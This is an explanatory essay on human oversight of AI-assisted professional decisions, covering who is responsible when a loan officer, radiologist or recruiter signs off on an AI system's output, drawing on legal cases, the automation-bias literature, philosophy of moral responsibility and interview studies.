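# Human oversight of AI-assisted professional decisions: roles, information access and intervention points

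## What does it mean for a professional to oversee an AI-assisted decision?

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person or organisation answers for and to which an AI system contributed a score, ranking, draft, summary or recommendation. Doctors, recruiters, benefit caseworkers and bank staff all make such decisions. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring the system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the presence of a human does not by itself create oversight. An organisation has to assign the role to particular people, train them for it and make room for it in its structure.

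### A loan application, from form to letter

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how consumer loans of up to about one million euros pass through German banks, drawing on a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19. An adviser at a German bank told the researchers about a customer who asked for a loan after accepting a severance offer from his employer. The severance pay would cover the ten months until his pension started.

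The man applies through an online form that has fields for standard financial data but no free-text field, so it doesn't record his severance arrangement. The bank's system calculates his creditworthiness from a credit agency's score and data such as income, expenses and account history. The loan officer sees the result as a traffic light. Green means she should generally approve the application, and red means she should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, and a risk analyst then reviews the application individually. The man's data show no current income, and his light is red.

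The banks in the study used fixed if-then rules without machine learning, although staff who worked closely with the system often thought it was AI. Newer designs show the officer more information. *CredWise* (2026), a framework for credit-risk assessment, leaves the lending decision to a human reviewer and provides a prediction, explanations, financial analytics and passages from the bank's policy. Suppose the officer's screen shows a low score, a short summary that describes the applicant as a man without income, and a suggested refusal.

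The company that developed the system and placed it on the market is the provider. The bank, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. The officer is a human in the loop, which *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. If the bank let the system send refusals by itself while an employee watched the cases and stepped in on exceptions, that employee would be on the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The meaning of "human in the loop" is not settled. Crootof and colleagues consider their own definition misleading because many other people shape what the system does, and Züger and colleagues extend the term to anyone who significantly influences the quality of the decisions.

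The officer can send the refusal or override the system, which means making a decision that departs from its output. The two published accounts of the German research differ somewhat on how free she is to override it. Züger and colleagues write that front-desk staff, and especially risk analysts, have a mandate to overwrite recommendations. According to their institute's summary, HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), front-desk staff have no decision-making authority where the data are clear, except in special individual cases. Both accounts describe a way to bypass the system. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. He would never have thought it possible until a colleague suggested doing everything manually.

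At least one intervention point falls between the officer's first look at the screen and the dispatch of the letter. This is a step at which a named person can still correct, stop, delay or escalate a case before the outcome takes effect. A decisive point is a step at which the outcome is in fact settled or strongly narrowed, whether or not anyone calls it a decision. For this applicant, it probably came when he filled in a form that had no place for his severance pay. After the letter is sent, the decision record remains. It stores the inputs, the system's output and version, what the officer saw and did, and her reasons. If the record holds only a red light and the officer's click of approval, a later reader will find nothing wrong with it.

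### Formal authority and real influence

The officer formally makes the decision, but by the time the file reaches her, the system may have filtered the evidence, ranked the options and set a default. In the severance case, the form filtered the evidence and the red light set the default, since agreeing with it takes no further work while approving means finding a reason and using a manual route. Ranking matters more in other professions. A recruiter with a ranked list of 300 applicants, for example, may never open the file at the bottom. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation involves intermediate steps, including a judgement about which data are relevant. The person making the final decision may not notice how far those steps have narrowed the choice.

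In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to determine which step in such a chain counts as the decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, since the agency would not owe her one for a decision it had not made, and the bank generally does not have the information to give one.

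The outcome can therefore be decided at another company before the loan officer opens the file. The ruling takes the German court's finding about banks as given and does not establish that every lender treats scores this way.

People in the trade describe their role differently. A credit risk expert told Züger and colleagues that the rating is one factor, that "people make the decisions", and that an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. This seems right for yellow cases, where the analyst has wide latitude and in effect reassesses the finances. It is less convincing for red cases, which do not normally reach an analyst. Interviews also record only what experts believe about their practice, not how often anyone departs from a recommendation.

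Professionals can have formal authority to change a decision but find it hard to use. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines for making changes, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In this kind of arrangement, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most critical failure of oversight because it creates an illusion of control.

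An officer with real authority may still follow the system too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The first leads to errors of commission, as when the officer accepts a wrong output and signs the refusal of the man with the severance pay. The second leads to errors of omission, as when the system shows a green light and she does not ask about the applicant's job, which ends next month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites aviation research in which flight crews followed an automated recommendation that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

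Overriding a model can improve a decision or make it worse, so more overrides do not necessarily mean better oversight. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a lending system that puts a yellow flag on uncertain predictions and leaves those cases to a human lender. A lender who grants a loan despite an uncertain negative prediction may be adding context that the model lacked, which matters most for groups on whom it has little data. But a lender who refuses an applicant whom the model rated, also with uncertainty, as low risk can leave that applicant worse off than the model alone would have. The danger is greatest where such refusals correlate with protected characteristics. In a mild version of this from the German interviews, an adviser described colleagues who turn down a sound customer because the bank once had a default in the same sector.

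### The ironies of automation

This difficulty predates AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described process plants and flight decks where engineers had automated normal operation and kept a human operator for abnormal conditions. She observed that designers who think the operator is unreliable still leave the operator whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator gets little support in doing them. The main ones are monitoring whether the automation works and, when it doesn't, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

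Both jobs become harder the less the operator does in between. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people can readily recall knowledge of the process only if they use it often. Operators in manual control also keep a mental picture of the plant's current state. A person who has to step in suddenly during a fault lacks this picture, which takes time to build. Some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build it.

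Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a human cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules if the computer was given the job because it considers more factors, faster and by more precise criteria. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate for these decisions, it is unclear whether the monitor's judgement should be trusted. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

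Only part of this applies to a bank. A loan file doesn't change while the officer reads it, and nobody has to stabilise anything within seconds. But the argument about skill applies rather well. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A risk expert told Züger and colleagues that someone with ten years' experience knows very quickly where to look. If the system settles the ordinary cases, it is hard to see how a junior analyst would gain that experience.

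The German arrangement does avoid part of the problem. The yellow light sends a doubtful case to a specialist who may assess it afresh, so nobody has to spot it among routine files. This works only when the system flags a case as doubtful, and it did not flag the case of the man with the severance pay.

### Purposes of a human in the loop

Whether the officer's presence achieves anything depends on what the bank, or a legislator, wants it to achieve. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify this. They list nine possible reasons for having a human in the loop, some of which are unrelated to improving decisions, such as protecting jobs or deliberately slowing a process down. Four purposes matter most for professional decisions.

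The most obvious purpose of oversight is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and garnish their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers contributed, but a review process that leaves 44 per cent of findings wrong is a poor safeguard. Catching discrimination appears to be harder still. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which personnel and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They followed an AI system just as readily whether or not it had been designed to be fair.

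Judging individual circumstances is a separate task, because the system can work as intended and still be wrong for a particular person. A medical risk estimate may assume that blood transfusions are an option, which is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Similarly, in the severance case, an officer who checks whether the system applied its rules correctly will find that it did. Züger and colleagues propose a separate role for this work, "special case handling", for staff who recognise when a case lies outside what the system can represent and who have a mandate to treat it differently.

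A third purpose of oversight is to give reasons to the people affected, who need them to accept a refusal or contest it. If the loan officer does not know how the score was produced, the reasons in her letter are rationalisations, and the applicant may correct the wrong thing.

Organisations and regulators also want someone to answer for the decision. Crootof and colleagues accept that the human in the loop may legitimately carry responsibility if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. However, an organisation can have a professional sign off on a decision without ensuring that they have any of these.

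The same set-up can serve some of these purposes and fail others. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds gives the bank a named person to hold responsible and the applicant a signed letter, but catches no errors. A gifted analyst who corrects many cases on instinct without recording reasons may improve the bank's results but leave a refused applicant with nothing to contest. Saying that a process "has a human in the loop" is therefore almost uninformative without saying what the human is there to do.

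All four purposes depend mainly on whether the responsible person can recognise the decisive points and influence them. An override button provides only a small part of that ability. To recognise what went wrong for the man with the severance pay, the officer would have to know that the form leaves things out and have reason to suspect that it had done so in his case. To change the outcome, she would need a manual route, permission to use it, and enough time before the letter goes out.

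## When is a person responsible for a decision that an AI system shaped?

The loan officer who signs the refusal of the man with the severance pay is responsible for handling his application properly, because that is her job. Whether she is to blame for the wrong refusal is a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates duties, such as a lawyer's towards a client, from whether a person is related to an action and its consequences in a way that makes it right to hold her accountable for them. It also separates moral from causal responsibility, so the officer isn't to blame for the refusal merely because her click sent the letter.

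### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if and only if she meets two conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that she had an adequate degree of control or freedom in acting, which on one standard reading means that she could have done otherwise. The epistemic condition requires that she knew enough to be held accountable for the action and its consequences.

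For professional decisions, it is useful to separate control from knowledge, because an organisation gives people control through authority and a working override, and knowledge through information and training. Some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, and they have a point, since a person who doesn't know which button stops a machine hardly controls it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

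*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) adapts these conditions to people who oversee AI systems. It assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to mitigate risk, and argues that a person needs four things to do that reliably: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three make the person morally responsible, and all four make the oversight effective. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the job.

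A person has causal power if they can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world, such as the system's output or its effects. Suppose an admissions officer sees that the AI system has ranked an applicant wrongly and enters a correction, but the committee works from the original ranking and never looks at corrections. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, because it only seems to make a difference. The officer has a full excuse for the applicant's rejection, unless she could simply have told the committee. An option that is real but unattractive still gives a person causal power. An adviser whose manager dislikes overrides, as in some of the Polish job centres, has this power as long as the override takes effect. The pressure makes him less to blame but does not excuse him entirely.

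Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, which risks exist, which interventions are available and what they would bring about. Operators of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, lacked it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the machine released radiation while its display indicated that it had not, after a technician rapidly typed a particular incorrect series of commands. Technicians therefore delivered further doses, and there were six known accidents with massive overdoses. A technician could have stopped the treatment, but could learn that something was wrong only from patients who felt pain. Until a patient complains, the technician is fully excused. After a complaint, the technician has a reason to investigate, and not knowing about the fault can at most reduce the blame for continuing.

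Self-control means that the person can choose any course of action in the situation and carry it out. It is rarely the only condition missing. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, but a person whose mind has wandered also loses track of the situation. The operator would lack only self-control if she saw the alarm and knew which button stops the vehicle, but was too sleep-deprived to press it in time. If her employer imposed a double shift on her, she has an excuse. If she volunteered for it knowing how tired she would be, she is still to blame, though less than a rested colleague who ignored the alarm.

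An overseer has fitting intentions if she means to do what her role requires, which is to mitigate risks while giving other interests their due weight. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, so he is fully responsible, and his bad intentions make him more blameworthy. A more ordinary problem with intentions may arise when a human resources manager has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the strongest candidates. If she lets an unfair ranking stand, the conflict between her tasks may make her less blameworthy because someone else built it into her job, but her unwillingness to correct the ranking does not.

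It is not always clear which condition has failed. People who work with a reliable system for a long time without bad consequences may stop checking it, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues think this could be a problem of either self-control or intentions. The difference affects blame, because a loss of self-control can excuse someone, unlike a lack of will.

Ignorance that is a person's own fault is also a problem for the account. A doctor who never opened the system's instructions lacks epistemic access, so on a literal reading she is not responsible for missing an error that the instructions describe. Most people would still blame her, because she could have read them earlier. Judging her therefore requires considering what she did before the decision as well as when she signed.

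### The responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody may meet the conditions. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this is what happens with machines that learn.

He starts from the ordinary way of assigning responsibility for a device. The manual specifies what the device will do, so an operator who uses it as specified can control it and accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. An operator with less control bears less responsibility, and in some accidents nobody is at fault and society bears the loss.

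A machine that continues to learn while in use does not fit this scheme. Its behaviour depends partly on experience that the programmer did not supply. If it is a neural network, nobody can directly inspect what it has learned; they can only test how it behaves. If it learns by trial and error, mistakes are a normal part of its operation. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a business meeting and causing considerable financial damage. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this. Since responsibility requires control and nobody had enough control, Matthias concludes that holding anyone responsible would be unjust. He also thinks that society cannot realistically give up such machines.

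Part of this argument does not apply to the bank. Its rules were fixed, and Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct a system that stores its knowledge as explicit rules. Someone could have noticed that the form had no place for severance pay.

Matthias also considers having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. He rejects the idea because such a system is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. In AI-assisted decisions, however, an expert is present, so the responsibility gap reappears only if she cannot check the output. Matthias suggests she may be unable to because the machine has information she lacks or handles too many variables too quickly. Bainbridge similarly argues that the monitor has an impossible task.

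I find the step from unpredictable errors to nobody's responsibility less convincing, even for learning systems.

The designers of the cancer system made false negatives very unlikely but guarded much less against false positives. Nobody could foresee which healthy patient would be misdiagnosed, but the designers chose this trade-off, and a hospital that used the system would be choosing it too. Matthias answers that society as a whole has accepted the risk. That may be true of a technology in general, but it does not cover a hospital's decision to use a particular system without, say, arranging a second test.

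*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis management technologies, summarises a classification of responsibility gaps by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. In a culpability gap, no one can be blamed. In moral and public accountability gaps, no one can explain why the outcome occurred, and in an active responsibility gap, no one is in a position to prevent harm. A bank that names the loan officer as the responsible person may appear to have closed the culpability gap, but she still cannot explain the score or prevent the next wrong refusal.

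### Tracking and tracing

One reply to Matthias is that people can control a system without predicting each of its outputs. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed this idea for autonomous weapons but meant it to apply more widely. They build on Fischer and Ravizza's view that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of that process and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

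The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. A system can give correct results and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. To meet the condition, a system must also respond correctly if the facts change, so the classifier would have to answer "wolf" for a wolf in a wide range of surroundings, and not for a husky.

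The severance case fails this test. The bank refuses people without income because they probably cannot repay. A process that tracked this reason would have distinguished the man from an applicant with neither income nor severance pay, but the two looked the same on the form.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which no one has both kinds of understanding. Programmers know the limits of a weapon but think that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Knowledge of the score and responsibility for the refusal were similarly divided between SCHUFA and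 the banks.

This only partly answers Matthias. It shows how an organisation could use a complex system without creating a responsibility gap, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a gap exists when nobody satisfies the tracing condition. Control also does not guarantee a good outcome, since a system can track bad reasons.

### Responsibility of the people who design the role

Another reply is that responsibility moves to the people who put the professional in her position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that if an operator cannot meet the conditions through no fault of her own, responsibility may trace back to those who designed, produced or maintained the system. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), which is about AI agents, goes further, arguing that policymakers should place responsibility entirely on the humans who configure the operational parameters.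 It recommends strict liability, under which a firm is liable without proof of fault.

There is a good case for looking first at the people who designed the loan form. They had time to think about unusual applicants and could have added a free-text field, whereas the officer had one file and a red light. But holding only them responsible goes too far. If the applicant had telephoned the officer about his severance pay and she had refused him anyway, she would share the blame. Sterz and colleagues' account allows several people to be responsible for the same risk.

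Moving responsibility upwards can recreate the gap at that level. The provider's engineers may not know how the bank uses the score, the bank's risk department may not know how the provider calculates it, and the manager who sets the caseload may know neither. Strict liability would ensure that someone pays and may be good policy, but it would not show that any of them was morally at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

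In practice, blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with limited control over a complex automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is one of Elish's main examples. Operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off auxiliary pumps that were supplying cooling water, which made the accident worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Plant management had also known about problems with clogged filters and ignored them. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human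 error in a front-page headline.

Elish also explains how rules can produce this result even when nobody is looking for a scapegoat. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew failed to recover from a stall that was in principle easy to correct. All 228 people on board died. The autopilot had done what its certification required, and no certificate covered its interaction with the crew, so only the pilots could count as having failed. A bank's files could give the same impression. If the software applied its rules correctly and the officer approved the result, a reviewer can find a mistake only in her approval.

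Operators do not always take the blame. In the Therac-25 case, it went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already established the cause. Her evidence is a few prominent accidents and mostly American press coverage, so it shows that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. She argues that the operators' share of the blame exceeded their share of the control, but she does not claim that they did nothing wrong.

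### Accepting a badly designed role

A professional might seem to lose this defence by taking the job. If a doctor agrees to sign far more AI-drafted reports than she can read, she can hardly use lack of time as an excuse later. Philosophers reason the same way about a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how van den Hoven applied this idea to pilots. A pilot should check his work environment before he enters it, or have others inspect it for him. If he could have done so but did not, and later finds that the system prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for the outcome.

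The objection is right in principle, but the drunk driver is an unusually easy case because he knew the danger and could have taken a taxi. A professional's responsibility for accepting a role depends on whether she had comparable knowledge and power at the time.

People often lack the knowledge they would need to be responsible for a decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that even a careful pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and infer that designers must not make the user's checks impossible or unduly difficult. A loan officer cannot investigate a score whose weighting is a trade secret, so she is not to blame for failing to discover a flaw in it.

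Power varies a great deal with seniority. A chief physician who negotiates the purchase of a system can insist on time for review. A caseworker whose employer introduces one in her fifth year can object or resign. Because she could resign, she does not have a complete excuse, but leaving would be a hardship, and her replacement would probably sign the same decisions. She seems only slightly to blame for staying.

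Her position changes as she learns more. After several months, she may know that the system regularly gets a certain kind of case wrong, and each time she signs off on such a case, she is making a new choice. She may not be able to correct the outcome, but she can usually report the problem and refuse to certify a review she has not carried out. If she does neither, she is responsible for that. The people who designed the role remain responsible for its design, because her accepting the role does not change what they knew and could have done differently.

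### An experiment on felt responsibility

Researchers can measure whether people feel responsible much more easily than whether they are responsible. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second flights. Towards the end of each flight, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system made six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the participant's group. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always selectable.

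Participants with one selectable action were faster and more accurate than the others. They also felt less responsible for a crash, and reported less knowledge and a weaker causal link to it. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions.

The gain in accuracy is unsurprising, because the only available action was always the right one. Participants could fail only by rejecting it or letting the time run out. The other groups did not differ overall, but a round-by-round analysis of the same experiment in *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) found that participants with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than those with two in the first round. By the ninth round the difference had almost disappeared.

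*Don't blame me* gives conflicting accounts of whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI system. According to the abstract, their ratings of the system's responsibility did not change between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between one action and six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, provided that people keep a meaningful choice, and they warn against leaving people with pseudo-options. The design of their experiment makes that warning more serious. Participants rated their responsibility only once, after a tenth round in which every action led to the drone crashing, so by the standard of Sterz and colleagues nobody had causal power over that outcome. Participants with two or more actions nevertheless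 felt more responsible than those with one, apparently just because they had several actions to choose from.

Felt responsibility is therefore poor evidence of actual responsibility. How guilty a doctor feels about an error may depend on how conscientious she is rather than on whether she could have caught it. The participants were also inexperienced, and the simulation had no real consequences, so professionals who answer to patients or clients may react differently.

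Feeling responsible still has some practical importance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include this awareness in the tracing condition partly because, they argue, people who do not see a system's actions as their own responsibility are less likely to prevent harm. If a hospital finds that its doctors do not feel responsible for AI-assisted diagnoses, it has reason to worry about how carefully they check them. Even if the doctors do feel responsible, the hospital still has to find out whether they can recognise and change a wrong diagnosis.

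## Which roles share an AI-assisted decision?

A doctor's chance of correcting a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis depends partly on the people who designed the system, bought it, and chose how suspicious a finding must be before it raises an alarm. In a large organisation, many people can be involved in a decision. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), an order of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, concerns allegations that the insurer UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny coverage for medical care, although its documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide. The court ordered UnitedHealth to name the people who designed, approved and implemented the program, and the members of its AI Review Board. The plaintiffs also wanted the names of everyone involved in issuing the notices that ended coverage. According to UnitedHealth,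 thousands of medical directors and care coordinators were involved.

### The people behind one head scan

Suppose a man comes to a hospital at night after a fall. An AI system analyses his head CT scan, misses a small bleed and leaves the scan low on the radiologist's reading list. Gaube and colleagues use a similar tool as a worked example. It marks suspicious regions, estimates the probability of a bleed, moves suspected cases up the list and can draft the report.

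The provider's designers know which scans they trained the system on and how it performed in their tests, and they can retrain it. They usually know much less about this hospital's scanners and patients. If these differ from those in the training data, the system may be less accurate.

The hospital's buyer can reject the system or insist on a local trial, but depends heavily on what the provider discloses. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined how well such disclosure works for US local governments. They read 39 completed copies of a form that a coalition of public agencies gives to AI vendors, which has 23 open-ended questions, and interviewed 19 people who fill in or use it. The answers often lacked the detail agencies needed on design, testing and governance. Agencies wanted to use the form to vet products, while vendors often treated it as marketing.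 The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete. Disclosure on these forms is voluntary and often public, so a hospital that negotiates in confidence may learn more.

Someone also has to set the threshold, the probability above which the system flags a scan. A lower threshold would catch more small bleeds, perhaps including this one, but also cause more false alarms. Whoever sets it affects every later patient, and needs to know how many false alarms the radiologists can handle before they stop taking flags seriously.

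The radiologist knows most about this patient. She sees the images, any earlier scans and the reason for the referral, and she can disregard the system's output. But she can't tell from one scan whether the system has been missing small bleeds since its last update. Her supervisor, a senior radiologist who audits the department's reports, might notice the pattern, though probably too late to help this man, and could then arrange second readings or more time per scan.

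The hospital's safety officer sees incident reports and figures for many patients, and can press for the system's suspension. But he depends on the radiologists to tell him about errors, and may never hear of missed bleeds that they quietly correct. A reviewer handling the patient's complaint has the whole file and knows how the case turned out. She can correct the report but can't undo the delay in treatment. An appeals reviewer at a bank has more power to remedy an error, because the bank can usually still grant a loan it has refused.

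### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues sort such roles into two layers. The task layer is the work itself, which here includes the diagnosis, the AI system, the doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols and IT. The oversight layer consists of the people who monitor this work and intervene in it, with their own tools and organisation. It usually needs at least three parts:

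- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they cause harm. The reporting radiologist compares the system's output with the images and the patient's history. If they disagree, she can look again, override the output or ask for a second opinion.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across cases. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers review figures every week or month, and after incidents or updates. They look for clusters of overrides or sudden changes in the number of alerts, and can recalibrate the system, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it.
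- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual requirements. Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies can demand retraining or withdraw a certificate. The framework's general definition has them monitoring in real time, but in the head-CT example they rely on periodic audits and incident notifications, which seems more realistic.

People in each part follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. An intervention can also be a message to people in another part. If the radiologist finds the man's bleed, she corrects the report and flags the discrepancy. The safety officer may then find several similar misses that occurred after a software update. The clinical lead can suspend the system for this use, inform the hospital's digital team and report the problem to the provider.

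One person can hold several roles. The radiologist is both a user in the task layer and the real-time overseer. This is practical because she is already reading the scan, but her check is not independent. If the scan's low place on the list has led her to expect a normal result, she brings the same expectation to overseeing.

The framework came out of a research seminar in 2025. It helps a hospital see which kind of monitoring it lacks, but Gaube and colleagues did not test whether hospitals organised this way miss fewer bleeds.

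### What the template exposed in hiring

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a documentation template to make it usable. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisational setting. For each part of the oversight layer, it then records the purpose of oversight, the supporting technology, the overseers and how they are organised. The overseer entry covers their skills, authority, responsibilities and intentions. The last section covers the four steps of the cycle, including which signals people receive, how often they check them and what they document.

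Small teams of the paper's authors filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT. In the hiring example, applicants record interview answers on video. An AI system trained on 1,000 earlier applicants transcribes the answers and gives each person a score from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager decides whom to invite and is also the real-time overseer. A technician monitors the system's overall performance and fairness figures, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems are fairness issues.

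Filling in the template revealed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers. Gaube and colleagues do not say which two, but the technician and the compliance officers are a plausible pair. Both may stop the system, are to use their own discretion, and document problems by reporting them to the other overseers. A technician who sees scores falling for one group could send a warning and assume that compliance will act, while the compliance officers assume that he would have stopped the system if the problem were serious.

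"Diffusion of responsibility" has a formal meaning as well as this psychological one. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a decision process admits diffusion if two agents can be responsible for the same outcome at once. For example, if two factories pollute a river and the fish die only because both did, both factories are formally responsible. The practical danger in hiring is that each overseer feels less need to act because the other could.

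The template makes this kind of overlap easier to see but doesn't require anyone to resolve it. Users may leave out any layer or item they consider irrelevant. The template comes with a recommendation to involve people with different kinds of expertise, but a human resources department that fills it in alone might well describe the same two overseers and see no problem.

### Assistant, arbiter and manager

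A chart of overseers also doesn't show what it is like to work under a particular arrangement. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who had used a decision-support system for at least three months. They were six doctors, five banking workers and five people in a group labelled "management", which ranged from crew members at a chain to a recruiting director. The interviews took place at work, lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers sorted the transcripts into 102 codes, and agreement was high when a second coder checked part of this work. They then compared who issued the decision in each field, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences.

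The study found three roles for AI. In one, it assists a worker who makes the decision and is accountable for the result. The doctors used AI this way. One radiologist wanted the system to warn him when features of a scan, such as slice thickness, might limit its performance. He also thought experts and trainees needed different information, but the system showed everyone the same information.

In the manager role, the AI system sets the expected course of action. The recruiting director could depart from its recommendation, but said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". A crew member wondered why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar. Explaining one shift would not have answered the question, which was about how the system distributed work over time.

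In the arbiter role, the system approves or denies and a worker has to explain the result. The five bank employees, who used automated underwriting systems for loans, were in this position. One of them described sitting in front of refused customers: "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position the "explainer-of-record".

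The bank staff often had little information to help them explain decisions to customers. A loan officer said that his system just returned "no" or "refer with caution". He recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other denied, and he could only apologise. Staff wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer could change to get a different result. An explanation that satisfied the employee would not be enough unless she could also pass it on to the customer.

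They also had little ability to correct decisions. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They judged that the system had not fully accounted for these circumstances, but they had few ways to add context or change its recommendation. The German adviser who heard about the severance pay had a similar problem, although his bank at least had a manual route. The American managers had this problem despite their seniority. Lee and colleagues also cite research on frontline supervisors who take the blame for algorithmic decisions that they can neither fully understand nor contest.

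Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for this mismatch, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes while the authority to decide them has shifted to the AI system. The term fits the employees' experience, but it can obscure which people hold that authority. Someone at the bank or its provider chose the lending criteria and decided that branch staff could not make exceptions. The loan officer needs to know who that is, because that person can change the rule.

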